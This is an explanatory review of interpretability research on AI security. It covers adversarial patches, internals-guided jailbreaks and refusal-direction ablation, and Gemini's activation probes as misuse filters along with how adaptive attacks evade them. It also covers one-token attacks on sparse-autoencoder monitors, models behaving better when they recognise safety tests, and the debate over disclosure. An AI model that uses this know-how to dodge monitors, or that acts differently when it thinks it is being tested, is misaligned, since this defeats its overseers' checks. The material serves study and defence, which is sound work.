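Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, worked in the opposite order, using an attack to learn about the network. Optimised patches usually look like noise, so they made theirs with an image generator, which produced recognisable shapes. The patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers tried a traffic light. Pasting one into a picture of a bee changed the classifier's answer from "bee" with 55%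 confidence to "fly" with 97%.

Some of the optimised patches also worked in the physical world. The researchers printed ten and photographed each beside nine objects. The network's average confidence in the intended wrong label was 0.31, more than half its level in the digital tests. The evidence for pasted objects such as the traffic light is weaker, because the published examples for each object are the six photographs out of 50 on which it worked best.

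Casper and colleagues also tried a method inspired by the activation atlas, which shows what a network associates with a class without first searching for an attack. They got nothing useful from it when they wanted to make Indian elephants look like African ones to the network. They had found the weakness by optimisation and then explained it through human interpretation.

In these experiments, knowledge of features helped more in explaining failures than in strengthening attacks. That mainly benefits developers, who can collect better training data once they know, for example, that a network confuses stitching with teeth. Casper and colleagues also found that training a network on their patches helped it resist similar ones.

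### Attacks on language models

Attacks guided by a language model's internals can outperform ordinary optimisation, at least on small or older models. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) tested such attacks with white-box access to four open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and its best internals-guided variant beat ordinary optimisation on all four. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), which used white-box access to one older open model, internal guidance reduced refusals more than ordinary optimisation did, but judges rated at most 9% of the output harmful.

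The ordinary optimisation in these comparisons also used the model's gradients. The results therefore measure the benefit of knowing which internal signals matter, beyond the benefit of having access to the model's internals. The low share of harmful output in the second comparison is another sign that measuring an attack's success by counting refusals overstates it.

An attacker who has a model's weights has simpler options than designing prompts from its internals, such as ablating the refusal direction or fine-tuning the model. Such prompts would matter more against closed models, but the attacker would have to develop them on an open model and hope that they transfer. Knowledge of the refusal direction has also made it possible to poison the data used to compute steering vectors, without access to the victim's copy of the model.

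### Probes as misuse filters

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of the public versions of Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems.

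A company could instead have a second language model check every request, but this might double its computing costs if the two models were of similar size. A probe costs very little to run because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. The simplest kind takes the activation xⱼ at each of the n tokens, measures it along a learned direction w, and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ

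The system flags the request if the average token score is above a threshold. This works badly for long prompts. Suppose the ten tokens of a malicious request score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the system flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.95, so the system doesn't flag it.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average would give 4 in both cases. One of the new designs does nearly this, adding up the highest scores along several learned directions. But with a maximum, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 100 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted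 average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence.

They could also have trained the probes on long prompts, but this would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers combined false alarms and missed attacks into one error score, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests unrelated to cybersecurity. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, because even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks. If one request in 100,000 were an attack and the false alarm rate were 0.1%, a million requests would contain ten attacks and produce about 1,000 false alarms.

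The two kinds of classifier can also be combined, with the probe deciding requests it scores very high or very low and a language model deciding the rest. When the probe passed on 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. If those requests are of typical length, this costs about a twelfth as much as sending every request to the language model. Another combination beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

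Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations also remained difficult. The probes checked only the user's input, so they could not catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request.

A filter that needs little compute is still useful as one layer of protection, because a company can run it on every request and save more compute-intensive checks for uncertain ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's broader plan, in which activations are one source of evidence alongside other classifiers and manual audits. The company can also restrict the most dangerous capabilities to approved users.

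Developers can also use knowledge of a model's internals to train defences, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses it to reduce the computation this training needs.

### Steering as a test

A model that recognises a safety evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the results too reassuring. Developers can use steering to check for this. They find a direction that separates test-like prompts from prompts that resemble real use, suppress it during the evaluation, and count how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic described such a test in its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested made some kinds of misbehaviour more common.

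Such a result needs a control, because Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios normally, 8% when the developer suppresses its awareness of the test, and 5% when the developer instead adds random vectors of the same length. Only three of the six extra percentage points would then be evidence that recognising the test had reduced misbehaviour.

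If behaviour doesn't change, the developer can't be sure that the model's awareness of the test has no effect, because that awareness could depend on several directions, as refusal seems to.

Steering can also test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how an automated agent could check a model for hidden gender bias this way. The agent would first train a probe to find out whether the activations contain information about gender, then steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether its answer changes.

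Evidence is mixed on whether examining a model's internals improves such audits. A survey by Barez and colleagues cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used activations to detect deceptive behaviour that standard tests of outputs had missed. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and behaviour that arises by accident might be harder to detect. The survey also cites a study in which current interpretability tools gave automated auditing agents no clear advantage.

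### Feature readings that change with one word

A probe finds only what it was trained to find. Sparse autoencoders could be more flexible, because a developer could watch all their features for suspicious ones. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how stable the feature readings are when someone tries to disturb them, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

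They changed or added a single token in a short prompt, after a search for the token that would have the greatest effect. They then compared the k most active features before the change, S, with the k most active afterwards, S′:

overlap = |S ∩ S′| / k

In Gemma 2 9B, a single token reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%, and results were similar in the other models. One token could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated prompt. When the researchers targeted features one at a time, they could switch off about 90% of them.

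To test whether the model's own activations had changed as much, they trained probes to detect a broad property of each prompt, such as whether it was harmful. The probes missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases on the altered prompts than on the originals, and at most 2.3 points more when the property was harmfulness. The activations therefore still contained information about these properties after most of the autoencoder's top features had changed.

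An autoencoder's cut-off helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the two strongest features, and features A, B and C have strengths of 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50. Raising C by 0.03 makes it replace B. The overlap between the features kept before and after the change is then only 50%, although the strengths have barely changed.

Some of the instability occurs without an attack. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%. But these replacements never switched any of the selected features on or off, so a monitor that tracks a few well-chosen features may be more stable in ordinary use than the overlap suggests. The prompts were also only about 5 to 30 tokens long, so one token was a substantial part of the text.

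The comparison shouldn't give developers too much confidence in probes either. The search looked for tokens that would disturb the autoencoder, so it didn't test how well the probes would withstand an attack aimed at them. Attackers can target any monitor that relies on activations, including a probe.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. They also suggest that developers could use the same attacks to find and discard unreliable features.

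### Whether to publish

A detailed explanation of a safeguard can help people get around it. Barez and colleagues point out that someone with access to a model could use a published account of its refusal mechanism to write requests that don't trigger a refusal. Attackers who know which features a monitor tracks can try to avoid activating them. Methods for correcting false facts in a model can also be used to insert new ones.

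The survey describes these dangers as current. It advises researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety mechanisms, and to withhold some of them. It also advises researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model to help the developer fix it before making the details public.

The case for openness is that outsiders can check a developer's claims and find failures that the developer missed. Open work also supports more demanding tests. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a system against adversaries who know all its safeguards. Shah and colleagues describe giving this knowledge to a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, or loosening the safeguards. These advantages for the red team make up for the extra effort a real attacker might make.

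Testers bypassed the defense known as representation rerouting once they adapted their attacks to it. A developer can run such tests without publishing how its safeguards work, by briefing its own red team in private. But then nobody outside can judge those safeguards or contribute an attack that its staff hadn't considered.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the risk is a reason for developers to take care in how they use and evaluate interpretability methods, but does not justify restricting the research. Cakar and colleagues argue for publishing attacks as well, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone describes them. They assume disclosure helps defenders faster than it helps attackers, but don't test this. They also admit that attacks may improve before adequate defences are in place, and warn against treating the need for white-box access as a lasting safeguard.

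### Open and closed models

The assumption that disclosure helps defenders faster than attackers is more plausible for closed models. A company that learns of a weakness can change its model or monitors for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a repaired version but can't recall the old copies, so an attacker can keep using a vulnerable copy. The attacker can also test it for as long as they like with no company watching for suspicious requests.

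An attacker who downloads a model can also leave out the probes, as with any other run-time defence, so knowledge of internals can protect that copy only through training that survives tampering. Casper estimates that this protection is still weak. Open weights also greatly help defenders by letting independent researchers study model internals. Most of what is publicly known about refusal directions comes from open models.

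The developer of a closed model has an advantage over outsiders because only its staff can read and change the model's activations. Publishing a probe's design gives away little of this advantage if the model's weights and the probe's learned parameters stay private. For example, an attacker who knows the formulas for the Gemini probes still can't calculate what score a prompt would get. For closed models, knowledge of internals has probably helped developers more than attackers.

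The advantage is incomplete, because attackers can learn from the system's responses or try inputs that worked on open models. A company that lets customers steer its model also gives them some of the access it would otherwise keep to itself. Anyone who steals the weights can do everything that the user of an open model can. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the security of the weights as part of the defence against misuse, and recommend limiting how many people can access them without anyone else's approval.
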